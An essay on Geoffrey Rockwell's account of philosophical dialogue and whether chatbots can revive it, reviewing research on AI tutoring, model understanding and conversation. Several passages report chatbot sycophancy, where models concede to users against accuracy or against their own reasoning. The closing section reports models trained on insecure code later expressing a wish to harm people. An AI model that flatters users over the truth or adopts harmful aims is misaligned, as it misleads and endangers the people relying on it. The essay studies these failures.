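# Geoffrey Rockwell on ChatGPT, chatbots and the tradition of dialogue

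## What Rockwell means by dialogue

Geoffrey Rockwell is a professor of philosophy and digital humanities (the use of computing to study texts and culture) at the University of Alberta in Canada. He wrote his doctoral thesis, *A Unity of Voices*, on philosophical dialogue, in which writers such as Plato and David Hume present ideas as a conversation between characters, and in 2003 he published a book on the subject, *Defining Dialogue*. Much of his other work has been on software for reading. His University of Alberta staff page, *Geoffrey Rockwell, PhD*, lists Voyant Tools, a suite of text-analysis programs that he co-developed, and TAPoR, a project he leads that documents such tools. In February 2024 the university's *Leading researcher aims to create a meeting of minds* announced that he had become a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a post in a programme that the Canadian Institute for Advanced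 Research (CIFAR) launched in 2017 to recruit and keep AI researchers. Rockwell took the appointment as a sign that CIFAR was looking beyond computer science. A year later he joined the research council of the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme. *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership* (Brooks, 2025) explains that the council advises CIFAR on work to understand, detect and reduce the risks of advanced AI.

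Dialogue helped draw Rockwell to AI. In an interview published by the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii, 2023), where he holds his chair, he told the computer scientist Alona Fyshe that AI has a long history of dialogue, from Alan Turing's test through ELIZA to ChatGPT. Turing, an English mathematician, proposed his test, the imitation game, in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine and tries to tell which is which. In *ChatGPT chatbots can help us rediscover the rich history of dialogue*, a 2023 essay in The Conversation, Rockwell attributed the game's appeal to its avoiding a formal definition of intelligence and relying on conversation, one of the most human activities. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, imitated a therapist. The program searched the user's sentence for key words, made changes such as "my" to "your",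 and returned the result as a question or a prompt. A remark about one's mother might bring a request to hear more about the family.

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that people use by conversing with it in ordinary language. Its replies come from a large language model, which engineers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually train further to answer as an assistant. To compose a reply, the model predicts the next fragment of text, adds it to the conversation so far, and predicts again. Rockwell told the University of Alberta that nobody paid much attention to AI until developers optimised a large language model for dialogue. This overstates the history, since CIFAR's own chairs go back to 2017. But GPT-3, an earlier model from the company behind ChatGPT, had been available for more than two years without attracting nearly as much public attention, and ChatGPT's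 conversational form plausibly explains part of the difference. In the same announcement, the university described a book in progress on dialogue and artificial intelligence.

### A conversation for others to overhear

The central claim of *Defining Dialogue*, according to the publisher's summary, is that all dialogue shares a mode of persuasion, whether spoken by Socrates in Athens, written by Plato, Cicero, Lucian, Valla, Hume or Heidegger, or exchanged on the internet. Someone arranges a conversation for an audience to overhear, and the author stays out of sight. Readers are in a sense present as eavesdroppers, and the script encourages them to judge between the characters and the positions they represent.

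In Plato's *Euthyphro*, for example, Euthyphro is about to prosecute his own father over a man's death, and he is sure that this is the pious thing to do. Socrates asks him what piety is and finds a fault in each definition he offers, until Euthyphro says he has to be somewhere else. Plato doesn't say who was right. Readers have to judge from what the two men said and how they said it, and Euthyphro's confidence is as much evidence as his definitions. This is close to Rockwell's view that dialogue is good for showing how people discuss ideas and how a position goes with a character, and for surveying the possible positions on a subject.

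An author who doesn't speak in a dialogue still has full control over its argument. Plato chose the two men and decided which of them would stumble, which is presumably why the publisher's summary calls a dialogue an "orchestrated" event. Some authors do appear in their dialogues. Cicero is a mostly silent listener in his own *On the Nature of the Gods*, and in the closing sentence he says which speaker he thinks came nearer the truth. Rockwell's account could accommodate this by treating Cicero as one more character, though readers have some excuse for taking the opinion as the author's own.

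Ordinary conversation lacks the arrangement and, usually, the audience. Two friends arguing over dinner are trying to convince each other, or just passing the time, and neither of them is talking for the benefit of a third party. The line isn't sharp, because spoken talk can acquire listeners. In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates tells the court that young men follow him about for the pleasure of hearing him question people, and those young men are already eavesdroppers in Rockwell's sense. (Turing's judge is not, since the judge in the imitation game asks the questions.)

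In a speech, one speaker addresses an audience directly, hoping to persuade it. An essay is similar. The essayist may quote opponents fairly and at length, but still decides how to present them and judges what they said. In a dialogue, the opponent can reply, and the reader judges the arguments.

Online exchanges are harder to fit into this account. In 2003 they mostly took place on mailing lists, newsgroups and chat rooms, where many people read and few wrote, so there were certainly eavesdroppers. It is less clear who orchestrated the exchanges, because nobody scripts a newsgroup thread. Perhaps each contributor writes partly for the silent readers, so the thread has many part-authors. The account would then still hold, but only with a much looser idea of what an author is.

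### Speroni, Bakhtin and the definition

Rockwell's theory of dialogue relies heavily on the Italian Renaissance, when dialogue was common enough, and hard enough to classify, that critics wrote treatises about it. Powell's synopsis of *Writing the Scene of Speaking*, a study of these treatises, describes Renaissance dialogue as closely tied both to dialectic and Platonic philosophy and to imaginative fiction. The classification matters because an author ought to answer for what a dialogue asserts if it is a piece of reasoning, but can disown any line in it if it is fiction.

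One of those critics was Sperone Speroni (1500–1588), a humanist and dramatist from Padua. According to de Capitani, he wrote his *Apologia dei dialogi* of 1574, a defence of his dialogues, to dispel an anonymous Roman gentleman's suspicion that he had written against Church doctrine. Speroni compared dialogue to comedy, which mixes voices that each have their own form and content. The miser talks like a miser and says what misers say, and nobody supposes that the playwright is recommending avarice. The comparison suited Speroni's defence because it implied that the views of his speakers were not necessarily his own.

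The author's absence from a dialogue is a convention that works only as long as readers honour it, and a censor might not. If dialogue is a mode of persuasion, as Rockwell holds, then a writer who gives a heretic good lines may be spreading heresy even if he never states it in his own voice. In 1632 Galileo published his dialogue on the Copernican system and gave one of the Pope's favourite arguments to Simplicio, the speaker who loses. The Inquisition tried Galileo the following year, and the dialogue form did not protect him.

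Rockwell's working definition of dialogue is "a unity of diverse voices". Comedy accounts for the diversity but not obviously for the unity. For that he turns to the essays of Mikhail Bakhtin (1895–1975), a Russian literary theorist who wrote mainly about the novel. Bakhtin admired Dostoevsky for creating characters whose outlooks carry as much weight as the author's own, so that the novel never reduces them to one message. More generally, he described the novel as a diversity of voices and kinds of speech that the novelist organises into an artistic whole, which is very close to Rockwell's definition.

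Each word of the definition rules something out. A catechism has two speakers but little diversity, because the pupil is there only to receive the teacher's doctrine. An anthology of essays for and against free will is diverse but not unified, because the contributors never talk to each other. A table of positions with the arguments for each could be both unified and diverse, but it would lack voices, that is, people whose manner of speaking bears on what they claim.

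Dmitri Nikulin takes Bakhtin much further than Rockwell does. According to a review by Vandevelde (2006), Nikulin's book *On Dialogue* extends Bakhtin's views on literature into a claim about existence, that to be is to be in dialogue. Rockwell's definition does not commit him to this claim. He is concerned with a genre and with what the summary of his book calls "the culture of thoughtful conversation" behind it. This makes his theory easier to test, because one can check whether a particular text fits.

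### Hume and the missing verdict

David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779) fits Rockwell's idea of dialogue very well. Three men discuss what reason can establish about God. Cleanthes argues that the order of nature points to a designer, as the order of a machine does. Demea, the most orthodox of the three, thinks God's nature is beyond human understanding. Philo, a sceptic, questions the analogy with machines, asking among other things why the world should resemble a watch more than an animal or a vegetable. In his Conversation essay, Rockwell explains that such works used dialogue to handle delicate subjects on which an author might prefer not to take a clear position. As a precaution, Hume left the book for others to publish after his death.

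At the end of Hume's dialogue, the narrator Pamphilus, a pupil of Cleanthes, declares that his teacher came nearest the truth. Many readers have not believed that Hume agreed, since Philo has most of the best arguments, while others point out that Philo seems to make large concessions in the final part. This dispute is possible only because Hume gives the verdict to a character. Pamphilus also gives a reason for using dialogue that is unrelated to caution. He says that some questions are so obscure that human reason cannot settle them, and that conversation is the natural way to treat them.

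Rockwell treats Hume as an exception for his period. Dialogue was a preferred form of philosophical writing in Plato and Xenophon's time, and Rockwell argues in The Conversation that its popularity "waxes and wanes as the culture of inquiry changes". The broad pattern looks right, since Athens and Renaissance Italy both produced many dialogues, while academic philosophers today publish articles. It is harder to say how much the culture of inquiry explains, because the clearest evidence about that culture is often the kind of writing it produced, which risks making the explanation circular. Hume was also less of an exception than the essay implies. George Berkeley had published his *Three Dialogues between Hylas and Philonous* in 1713, and he had no wish to hide his views. Philonous speaks for Berkeley, while Hylas raises objections and eventually gives in.

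In a 2023 interview that Amii published, Fyshe asked Rockwell for the philosophy of dialogue "from a simple perspective". He answered that dialogues let one bring different positions on a subject together without resolving them, and without announcing at the end that "he wins". He was describing something dialogues allow. A definition that required an open ending would exclude Berkeley's book and a fair amount of Plato, including the *Phaedrus*, where on Rockwell's own reading Socrates argues for the superiority of dialogue over speeches.

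This seems to conflict with the claim in *Defining Dialogue* that dialogue persuades, because persuasion normally favors one view and a conversation that declares no winner seems not to. The two claims are compatible if readers reach the verdict themselves. The script encourages them to judge, and it can do that well, perhaps better, when no character judges for them.

*On Rockwell on Dialogue* (2008), a blog note on the thesis, suggests more specifically that when a dialogue teaches, the reader nearly identifies with either the respondent, who is humiliated, or the questioner, who humiliates him. In this account, the reader then breaks away and leaves behind some opinions and some bad reasoning. Suppose a reader of the *Euthyphro* starts out agreeing with Euthyphro that piety is whatever pleases the gods. Socrates points out that the gods quarrel, so the same act may please one and anger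 another. The reader shares Euthyphro's embarrassment but, unlike him, stays to think about the problem. Although no one has won the argument, Plato has persuaded this reader to give up an opinion without supplying a replacement.

This works less well away from Socratic questioning. Hume's three speakers hold developed positions, and a reader can follow the whole debate without feeling humiliated. The blog note adds that the mechanism seems to require someone reading alone and for the first time. Someone who returns to the *Euthyphro* knows that the definitions will fail, and can at most choose to play along. The note suggests that such a reader may get something subtler from the text. It also quotes the thesis's remark about a dialogue by Heidegger, "Dialogue is recursive", and raises the question of whether this holds for dialogue in general.

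A dialogue with no declared winner may also be less neutral than it looks. The author decides how clever each speaker is, who speaks last, and which objections to leave out. Readers judge Philo and Cleanthes on evidence that Hume selected, and they may hold their verdict more firmly because they believe they reached it themselves.

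## The argument that chatbots can revive dialogue

Rockwell's essay appeared in The Conversation no later than 10 February 2023, when Mellow (2023), in *Physical and Mental Health*, an online collection of links, reposted it. ChatGPT was then about ten weeks old. Teachers were worried about students using it to write essays, and readers could no longer be sure who or what had written the text in front of them. Rockwell proposed a different question, how people might use chatbots to learn, and looked to the history of philosophical dialogue for an answer. He doesn't set his argument out formally, but it runs roughly as follows:

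1. Dialogue is a model for teaching and for inquiry, as well as a genre of writing.
2. A speech or an essay can't adapt to its audience, and a dialogue can.
3. Chatbots can now hold dialogues with anyone.
4. Students who make dialogues with chatbots, and assess them, have to ask what a dialogue is for, which gives them a reason to reread the ancient ones.
5. So chatbots could lead people to rediscover dialogue.

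The conclusion is modest, since one good seminar would be enough to show that people *could* rediscover dialogue. The argument is more interesting if chatbots are fairly likely to have this effect, or if teachers can produce it deliberately. Whether either is true depends on how strong the premises are.

Dialogue has served teaching, inquiry and literature, but these uses are quite different. A teacher questions a pupil without a script, while a written dialogue such as the *Euthyphro* is scripted throughout. Chatbots might revive live questioning or the written genre without reviving both.

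### An ethics professor and some student dialogues

Rockwell had already tried some of this himself by creating an ethics professor on Character.AI, a service where users make fictional characters for others to talk to. People can question the professor and keep a record of the conversation, which he points out they couldn't do with a textbook. He also warns them not to trust everything it tells them, since the site carries a notice that the characters' statements are made up. Rockwell tried and failed to get the professor to admit that it is unethical to fool people by pretending to be human. He doesn't reproduce the exchange, so readers can't tell whether the program defended the pretence or changed the subject. A service designed to keep its characters in their roles might well produce this result, so the failure is weak evidence about chatbots in general.

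In his teaching, Rockwell asks students to generate dialogues with various chatbots. They then have to think about how to script an effective dialogue and how to judge one. The University of Alberta profile describes a different exercise, not mentioned in Rockwell's essay, in which students wrote questions for the ethics professor. Questioning a character makes a student a participant in the conversation rather than its author.

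Rockwell also asked Lex.page, a writing tool with a built-in AI, about AI and dialogue, and included three of its passages, with labels, in the essay. They cover the commercial uses of conversational AI, Turing's test, and the way Xenophon's Socrates questioned people. The passages are competent but rather flat. Rockwell doesn't argue with any of them, so they add a second voice only as quotations from an encyclopedia would.

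Rockwell's answer to the worry about plagiarism is to train students to work with AI writing assistants. The students could use chatbots to find ideas, alternative approaches and research questions, and then edit the results into a coherent whole. This may be sensible, but a student could follow the advice while thinking very little.

Suppose, for example, that two students have to write about whether a promise to a dead friend is still binding. One types the question into a chatbot, gets five paragraphs, smooths the transitions and hands them in. The other asks the chatbot to play a lawyer who thinks that promises lapse at death, and she writes the part of the surviving friend. The lawyer gives in after one objection, so she tells the chatbot to keep defending its position and tries again. This time it replies that there is nobody left to wrong. She can't answer that at first, but later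 thinks of a case about a will. Then she cuts two pages and moves the lawyer's best line to the end. Both students used a chatbot and edited what they got, but only the second had to understand why an objection worked.

### What the *Phaedrus* asks for

Rockwell takes his contrast between speeches and dialogue from Plato's *Phaedrus*. His reading works better for essays than for speeches. Socrates says at 277c that a skilled speaker gives simple speeches to simple souls and complex ones to complex souls, so a speaker can adapt a speech to its audience, at least in advance.

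Socrates' main complaint in this part of the dialogue (274 to 277) is about writing. He tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth presents writing to King Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that people will stop exercising their memories and rely on marks outside themselves. Pupils will read a great deal without being taught, and will seem wise to themselves and others while knowing very little. Socrates then compares written words to painted figures, which look alive but stay silent when someone questions them. He says that a text repeats the same thing to every reader and needs its author to defend it.

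A chatbot can adapt to its audience much better than a text can. It answers questions, and it can rephrase an explanation for a reader who didn't follow. Rockwell was right to see this as a real change from the textbook. But Plato's own dialogues can't answer questions either. The American Scholar's *Words, Words, Words* describes them as pale images of conversation, and raises the possibility that ChatGPT will return the academy to its beginnings. The ability to adapt to an audience is therefore a reason to value live conversation, but not written dialogue, which is the subject of Rockwell's book.

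Thamus's complaint is harder to answer. Socrates considers writing inferior to the living speech of someone who *knows*, and who chooses a suitable pupil and teaches him things he can later defend for himself. Being able to reply is only part of this. If fluent replies leave pupils thinking that they have learned something when they haven't, a chatbot could be worse than a book, because a book can't reply and so at least leaves them to think for themselves.

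*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) tested something close to this. According to Knowledge at Wharton, nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey practised mathematics in three groups. One group had GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. Another had GPT Tutor, which used input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The third had only traditional resources such as the textbook. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that access to GPT Base improved performance during practice by 48%, and access to GPT Tutor by 127%. When the researchers took the chatbots away, the GPT Base students did 17% worse than students who had never had one. GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm, but *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) points out that its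 users learned no more than the students with textbooks and notes.

Some of the GPT Base students copied the chatbot's wrong answers onto their practice sheets. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* also reports a mismatch between how much students thought they had learned and how they performed, roughly as Thamus predicted.

Contractor and Reyes (2026) reported more reassuring results from a newer trial in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it, and they let a randomly chosen group use AI. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, the students with AI access scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the others, a respectable effect for education. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread.)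 A week later the gain was 0.21, though the evidence for it was weaker (p = 0.068). The students with AI access rated their own knowledge no higher than the others did, so on average AI did not give them a false sense of wisdom.

The result seems to depend on how students used the AI. Contractor and Reyes classified 61% of the users as working with it, mainly by having it explain concepts, and 9% as having it do the work for them. Students who handed over the work submitted much better essays than the control group, but the advantage was gone a week later, when they wrote without AI. There were only a handful of these students, and they chose how to use the tool, so they may already have cared less about the topic. Still, like the Turkish experiment, the finding supports using a chatbot for hints or explanations and counts against using it to produce the work. Neither study shows that a chatbot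 can do what Socrates did, since asking for an explanation is closer to consulting a very good reference book.

### A partner who gives way

Socrates usually refutes people, as he does Euthyphro, by showing that their view conflicts with other things they accept. This only works if the questioner is willing to contradict the other person, but chatbots tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering their users at the expense of accuracy. One likely cause is that developers train models on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

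Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, measured how often eight current models give way to a user. They asked each model a question and then pushed their own answer in three further messages. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the models ended up adopting a wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about well-established facts and in 29.7% of those about logic puzzles where refuting the wrong answer required many clues. On personal choices, which had no correct answer, the models ended up adopting the user's preference in 77.0% of conversations.

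Euthyphro's decision to prosecute his father is a personal choice, and he is very sure of it. Endorsing someone's personal choice isn't always a fault, but Socrates would have made no progress by endorsing this one. The rate was much lower, at 13.1%, on contested political questions, where developers train models to stay neutral. Neutrality is better than flattery, but a neutral partner doesn't refute anyone either.

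Models rarely abandoned the right answer to a puzzle they could solve. Most concessions came from models that couldn't find the answer. When Yang and colleagues set two of the models to maximum reasoning, those models stopped conceding on the hard puzzles altogether. More reasoning is therefore a good remedy when an answer can be checked, but it is much less clear that it would help with a question such as what piety is.

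*SPINE* (2026) is less reassuring. It introduces a test in which each challenge is based on the model's previous reply, as a student's objection would be. Models often conceded even though their written reasoning still contained the correct position. This is a particular problem for Socratic conversation, because Socrates repeatedly asks people to say only what they believe. Otherwise he would be refuting a view that nobody holds.

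Users can ask a chatbot to disagree with them, and Rockwell wanted teachers to train students to think critically about its replies. But a preliminary study, *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), suggests that better AI literacy and advice on prompting may not be enough by themselves.

Another option is to design the chatbot to ask the questions, as Asher and colleagues did. In their experiment, 400 adults practised turning descriptions of fences into equations. After each attempt, some saw only the correct answer and others read an explanation. Another group talked to a chatbot that withheld the answer and asked questions. One participant had to allow for a ten-foot gate in a fence but left out the whole side. The chatbot asked whether the gate took up the entire side or only ten feet of it, and the participant then got the equation right. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates similarly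 questions a slave boy who is trying to double the area of a square. The boy gives two wrong answers before the questions lead him to the right one.

The people who had the questioning tutor later scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on problems like the ones they had practised than those who had read explanations. They also found the session less frustrating, although it took nearly twice as long. The difference in scores only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and the tutor gave no advantage on problems that went beyond the practised skills. However, Asher and colleagues had publicly predicted that the tutor would bring no benefit, so they were unlikely to have been looking for this result.

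This trial supports Rockwell more than the others do, because the benefit came from questioning and not from better explanations. But the tutor had the correct equation from the start and steered people towards it, much as Socrates does in the slave boy's lesson. The trial is a poor model of the *Euthyphro*, where there is no known answer to steer people towards.

Many pupils in ordinary schools may not converse with a chatbot when offered one. Asher and colleagues describe a two-year randomised trial, run by Oreopoulos and Low, of the tutoring chatbot Khanmigo in 18 middle schools. The median student sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised, and only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Test scores rose by a small amount, 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) followed 148 students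 in a university mathematics course. Earlier access to an AI tutoring system was associated with better homework but not with better exam scores. Students who used the system's chatbot more tended to do worse in the exam, possibly in part because less confident students used it more.

Chatbot tutoring can work much better than this. *StudentBench* (2026) measured learning on questions from the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, and found that AI tutoring was statistically equivalent to tutoring by human experts. In the mathematical sessions, students who got more practice questions right also learned more. The most likely explanation for the difference between these studies is that a tutoring chatbot helps people who work through the problems with it, and many pupils don't do this on their own.

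### Dialogues as coursework

One way to get students to take part in a dialogue is to assess it. In *Reviving the Philosophical Dialogue with Large Language Models*, Smithson and Zweber (2024) argue that introductory philosophy courses should rely less on papers and more on conversations between a student and a chatbot, because a paper doesn't show the thinking behind it. One student may reach an argument after several drafts while another copies the structure of a sample paper, and the two may hand in nearly identical papers. Language models made this old problem much worse, and better detection would not solve it, because a student caught using a chatbot still hasn't learned any philosophy.

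In one of their assignments, a dying woman makes antisemitic remarks in front of a visitor, not knowing that the visitor's family is Jewish, and her daughter has to decide whether to confront her. ChatGPT argues against a confrontation and the student argues for one. The grade depends on whether each of the student's replies takes up the point just made and pursues it further, not on who wins. The student then cuts the conversation to four pages without rewriting any of it and submits a link to the full transcript.

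Smithson and Zweber graded about 500 such dialogues in 2023 and suspected cheating in two. Among more than 300 papers from the same period, they successfully prosecuted dozens of cheating cases. They also report that many students said they enjoyed arguing with ChatGPT. This is decent evidence that the exercise is practical and popular. But the two teachers were reporting on their own assignment, had no comparison group and didn't test what students learned, so their report is weak evidence that the exercise teaches philosophy better than papers do.

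Some readers had doubts when Smithson and Zweber presented the idea on the philosophy blog Daily Nous. One thought the sample student's lines sounded machine-written, and another couldn't see the discussion getting any deeper. Smithson and Zweber replied that the unedited transcript contained many clumsy sentences. They also responded to the objection that the exercise isn't real dialogue, saying that this doesn't matter much as long as it is useful.

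Teachers have also found a use for ChatGPT's mistakes in philosophy. Descartes seems to rely on clear and distinct perception to prove that God exists, and on God to guarantee clear and distinct perception. When students debated this circle with ChatGPT, it caricatured what Descartes meant by such perception, and the teachers could tell which students understood him by seeing who corrected it. Smithson (2024), in *Large language models (LLMs) are often poor philosophers*, compares the models to the sophists, whom philosophers have always had to confront. This comparison addresses the problem of sycophancy, because the student takes the role of Socrates and the chatbot only has to be worth refuting.

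These advantages may not last, because chatbots that are better at playing Socrates are also likely to be better at playing the student. Smithson and Zweber, writing about the models of 2023, thought cheating was difficult partly because ChatGPT didn't naturally ask for clarification, point out a misstep, or lead up to an objection with a series of questions. The tutor in Asher and colleagues' experiment asked pointed questions because it was instructed to. A student could give similar instructions to a second chatbot and copy its lines into the first, and the transcript would look fine.

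Smithson and Zweber also disagree with Rockwell about why the exercise is valuable. They like it because students already know how to argue with friends and family and don't need dialogue explained to them, while Rockwell likes it because it makes students ask questions. Both could be right, since most people can hold an argument but few have arranged one for someone else to read. Students in Smithson and Zweber's course start doing this only at the editing stage, when the result has to make sense to a stranger.

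Neither of these accounts shows that students went back to Plato. Rockwell writes only that they now have a reason to reread ancient dialogues. None of the trials asked people to write a dialogue. Teachers could set this exercise before chatbots existed. Smithson and Zweber cite a 1979 article by Mark Coppenger that recommended dialogue assignments as a way to avoid common problems with papers. A chatbot might add an opponent whose lines the student didn't write. A student who writes both parts will be tempted to give the other side weak arguments, and a chatbot can produce an objection she hadn't thought of, provided it doesn't agree with her first.

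## What a conversation with a language model is and is not

Near the end of the interview that Amii published in December 2023, Fyshe asked Rockwell whether "think" and "understand" are the right words for what large language models do. He replied that "the cat was out of the bag" once people had coined the phrase "artificial intelligence". He seems to have meant that it is too late to change the vocabulary, and he didn't propose a better one. Instead, he asked for enough AI literacy that people know a language model doesn't understand what they write in the way they do. He said it is "sort of predicting what words should come after".

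Rockwell denies only that models understand as people do, which leaves room for some other kind of understanding. He also said that a model is not "making a series of associations", which is odd, since people often explain prediction in terms of statistical associations between words. But his remarks were unscripted, and Amii edited the transcript.

His answer is about understanding. It doesn't settle whether an exchange with a chatbot is a conversation, or whether it is a dialogue in the sense of his 2003 book, and an exchange can have some of these features without the others. Two people complaining about a late bus understand each other and are having a conversation, but not a dialogue in Rockwell's sense. The *Euthyphro* is a dialogue in that sense, but its speakers are characters on a page who understand nothing, and any understanding belongs to Plato and his readers.

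### What prediction shows about understanding

"Predicting words" is still a fair description of how a model produces a reply, but it leaves out much of how developers make the model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the process at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In pre-training, the model learns to continue books, news articles, computer code and forum threads. In post-training, developers give it conversations between a user and an assistant, and adjust it so that helpful, accurate replies become more likely and harmful or inaccurate ones less likely. The model still computes a probability for each possible next word, but the probabilities now reflect what the developers rewarded as well as what people tend to write. According to the same paper, the scale of post-training grew substantially during 2025.

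Prediction is also harder than it sounds. Marks and colleagues give the example of a text that asks for 347 × 28 and begins a worked solution. A model might have memorised the answers to common sums, but there are far too many sums to memorise them all, so it needs some method of multiplying to continue such texts reliably. The training goal determines which outputs count as good, but we can learn little from it about how a model produces them. *Against LLM reductionism* makes the same point about next-word prediction. Rockwell's premise is true, but his conclusion doesn't follow from it alone. Nor does the opposite conclusion, because a model might predict well by shallow means.

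In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked inside five openly available Qwen-3 models as they continued sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is "an", but only because "accountant" comes after it. Only the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" reliably. Hanna and Ameisen found internal activity that represented "accountant" before the model produced the article. Switching this activity off made "an" less likely, and amplifying it in cases where a model had failed made "an" more likely. The choice of one word thus depended partly on a later word, which Hanna and Ameisen call latent planning.

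"Accountant" is only one word ahead, and the Qwen models planned much less over longer distances. When completing a couplet, they often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the line to lead up to it. Earlier work had found a case where Claude 3.5 Haiku did shape the line. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model's internal representation of "rabbit" influenced both the rhyme and the words before it.

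Finding a word inside a model doesn't show that the model is using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read information about the coming rhyme from the activity of several large models at the end of a couplet's first line. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. One model, Gemma-3-27B, switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples, while the rest hardly changed. *Before the Choice* (2026) adds that a signal about future options may come partly from the tool researchers use to read the model, if the tool has learned to reconstruct those options.

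These experiments are evidence against the idea that a model never represents anything beyond the next word. They don't show that it understands accountancy, and people disagree about what would. *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* argues that statistics amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense", so someone who still denies it needs to propose a test that the models would fail.

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, prefers to ask when a word such as "belief" is appropriate. He had once written that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he denied that this made a chatbot "just" a predictor. He thinks the word "belief" applies most naturally to creatures that go and find things out. A simple chatbot can't walk over to a pot and see whether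 it is full of water, but the word needs fewer caveats as systems become able to see, search the web, run programs, and perhaps control a robot's body. Rockwell's denial was therefore easier to defend for the ChatGPT of early 2023 than for current systems, which can do several of these things.

### Whether chatbots converse

Some people in Rockwell's own field would deny that anyone has a conversation with ChatGPT. In *what chatbots chat you into*, a post on the digital humanities mailing list Humanist, Tim Smithers (2024) wrote that "Chatbots don't chat". He argues that two people discussing understanding may notice that they mean different things by the word and sort this out, but when they start applying it to machines without warning, they easily assume that its meaning hasn't changed. Smithers calls the result "terminological mush". In his view, only humans write, while machines generate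 text, and if a person changes her mind after reading such text, she alone has changed it.

James Rovira (2024), replying on the list under the same subject line, agreed that chatting with a chatbot isn't comparable to chatting with a person. But he thought a message could influence a reader even if its source had no agency and meant nothing by it. Literary theorists have located meaning in the author, the text or the reader, and only those who locate it in the author would have trouble accepting this. Rovira seems right, because people have changed their minds after misreading a sentence and taking from it something nobody meant.

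Denis (2026), in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent*, argues the opposite, that these exchanges are real conversations and not simulations. A computer model of a storm doesn't make anything wet, but a calculating program really multiplies and a chess program really plays chess. Denis thinks conversation is more like chess than like a storm, because it consists of addressing someone, responding, taking up what the other party said, contesting it and changing direction. In his example, a researcher proposes a hypothesis and a chatbot objects. She challenges the objection and the chatbot reformulates it. She may end up with a distinction she didn't have before, which a book could also have prompted, though without replying to her.

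Denis considers two objections. The first is John Searle's argument that a system could manipulate symbols well enough to give good answers in a language without understanding it. Denis accepts that good answers don't prove understanding, but replies that a lack of understanding doesn't make the exchange fictitious. The second draws on Robert Brandom's view that people who assert something take on commitments that others can hold them to. A chatbot can produce the words of a promise or an apology without taking on any such commitment. Denis grants this, and concludes that the conversation is real but asymmetrical.

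The comparison with chess makes Denis's case look stronger than it is. The rules of chess fix what counts as a move, so nobody needs to know what the program meant by it, but conversation has no such rules for what counts as an objection. Someone who follows Searle or Brandom could say that an objection requires a speaker who means it. Denis complains that his opponents assume that conversation needs understanding, but he more or less assumes that it doesn't in his own list of operations. He and Smithers also agree on most of the facts. Neither thinks a chatbot understands its words or takes responsibility for them as a person does, and much of their dispute is about how widely to use the word "conversation".

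Connolly, in *Conversations with Chatbots*, takes a position between them. He starts from a minimal definition of conversation, in which the parties take turns in a shared language and make contributions that are roughly sensible and related to what came before. Older chatbots took turns in a shared language but soon stopped making sense. Current ones meet the whole definition and can also ask for clarification and repair misunderstandings, which is much of what Smithers reserves for people.

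Connolly finds it hard to explain how chatbots could hint. If a professor writes in a student's reference only that his handwriting is excellent, the reader concludes that she thinks little of him. On the standard theory, a hint like this works only if the audience takes the speaker to believe what she is hinting at. Connolly sees nothing in a chatbot's design that would justify crediting it with beliefs, yet chatbots seem able to handle some hints. Either chatbots aren't really hinting, or the theory needs to change.

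### Meeting a character

Another answer is that the user converses with a fictional character, not with the model. Benjamin Schmidt (2023) argued this in *You've never talked to a language model*, written in February 2023 after Microsoft's Bing chatbot had declared its love for a journalist. He asked readers to imagine turning a chessboard around mid-game. Human players would be confused, but two chess engines would carry on as before. Similarly, a language model predicts both sides of a conversation, and only the software restricts it to writing one of them. Schmidt concludes that the model is the author of a character, and that it makes no more sense to think this character is real than to think Hamlet is. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, develops a related account based on make-believe.

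How a chatbot works partly supports this. Shanahan and Singler (2024) explain in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* that at each turn the model receives the whole conversation so far, laid out like a theatre script with tags for the speakers. But post-training has probably made the two parts less equal than Schmidt suggests, since developers use it to improve the assistant's lines and not the user's.

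Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a chatbot is more like an improviser than an actor who studies a scripted part in advance. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks some yes-or-no questions, gives up and requests the answer. If she then regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because it had never settled on one. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot could avoid this by recording an object in hidden notes. Many current models do write out private reasoning before they reply.

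Marks and colleagues think that post-training refines one character, which they call the Assistant. Some of their evidence is anecdotal. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Presumably no developer trained it to say this, but one might expect it from a model that draws on human characters in its training data.

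Training models to write insecure code provides stronger evidence. These models may later express a wish to harm people, even in conversations unrelated to code. This largely stops if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. On the character view, someone who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious, while someone who writes bad code on request is only following instructions. The difference is hard to explain if training teaches only a habit of writing bad code.

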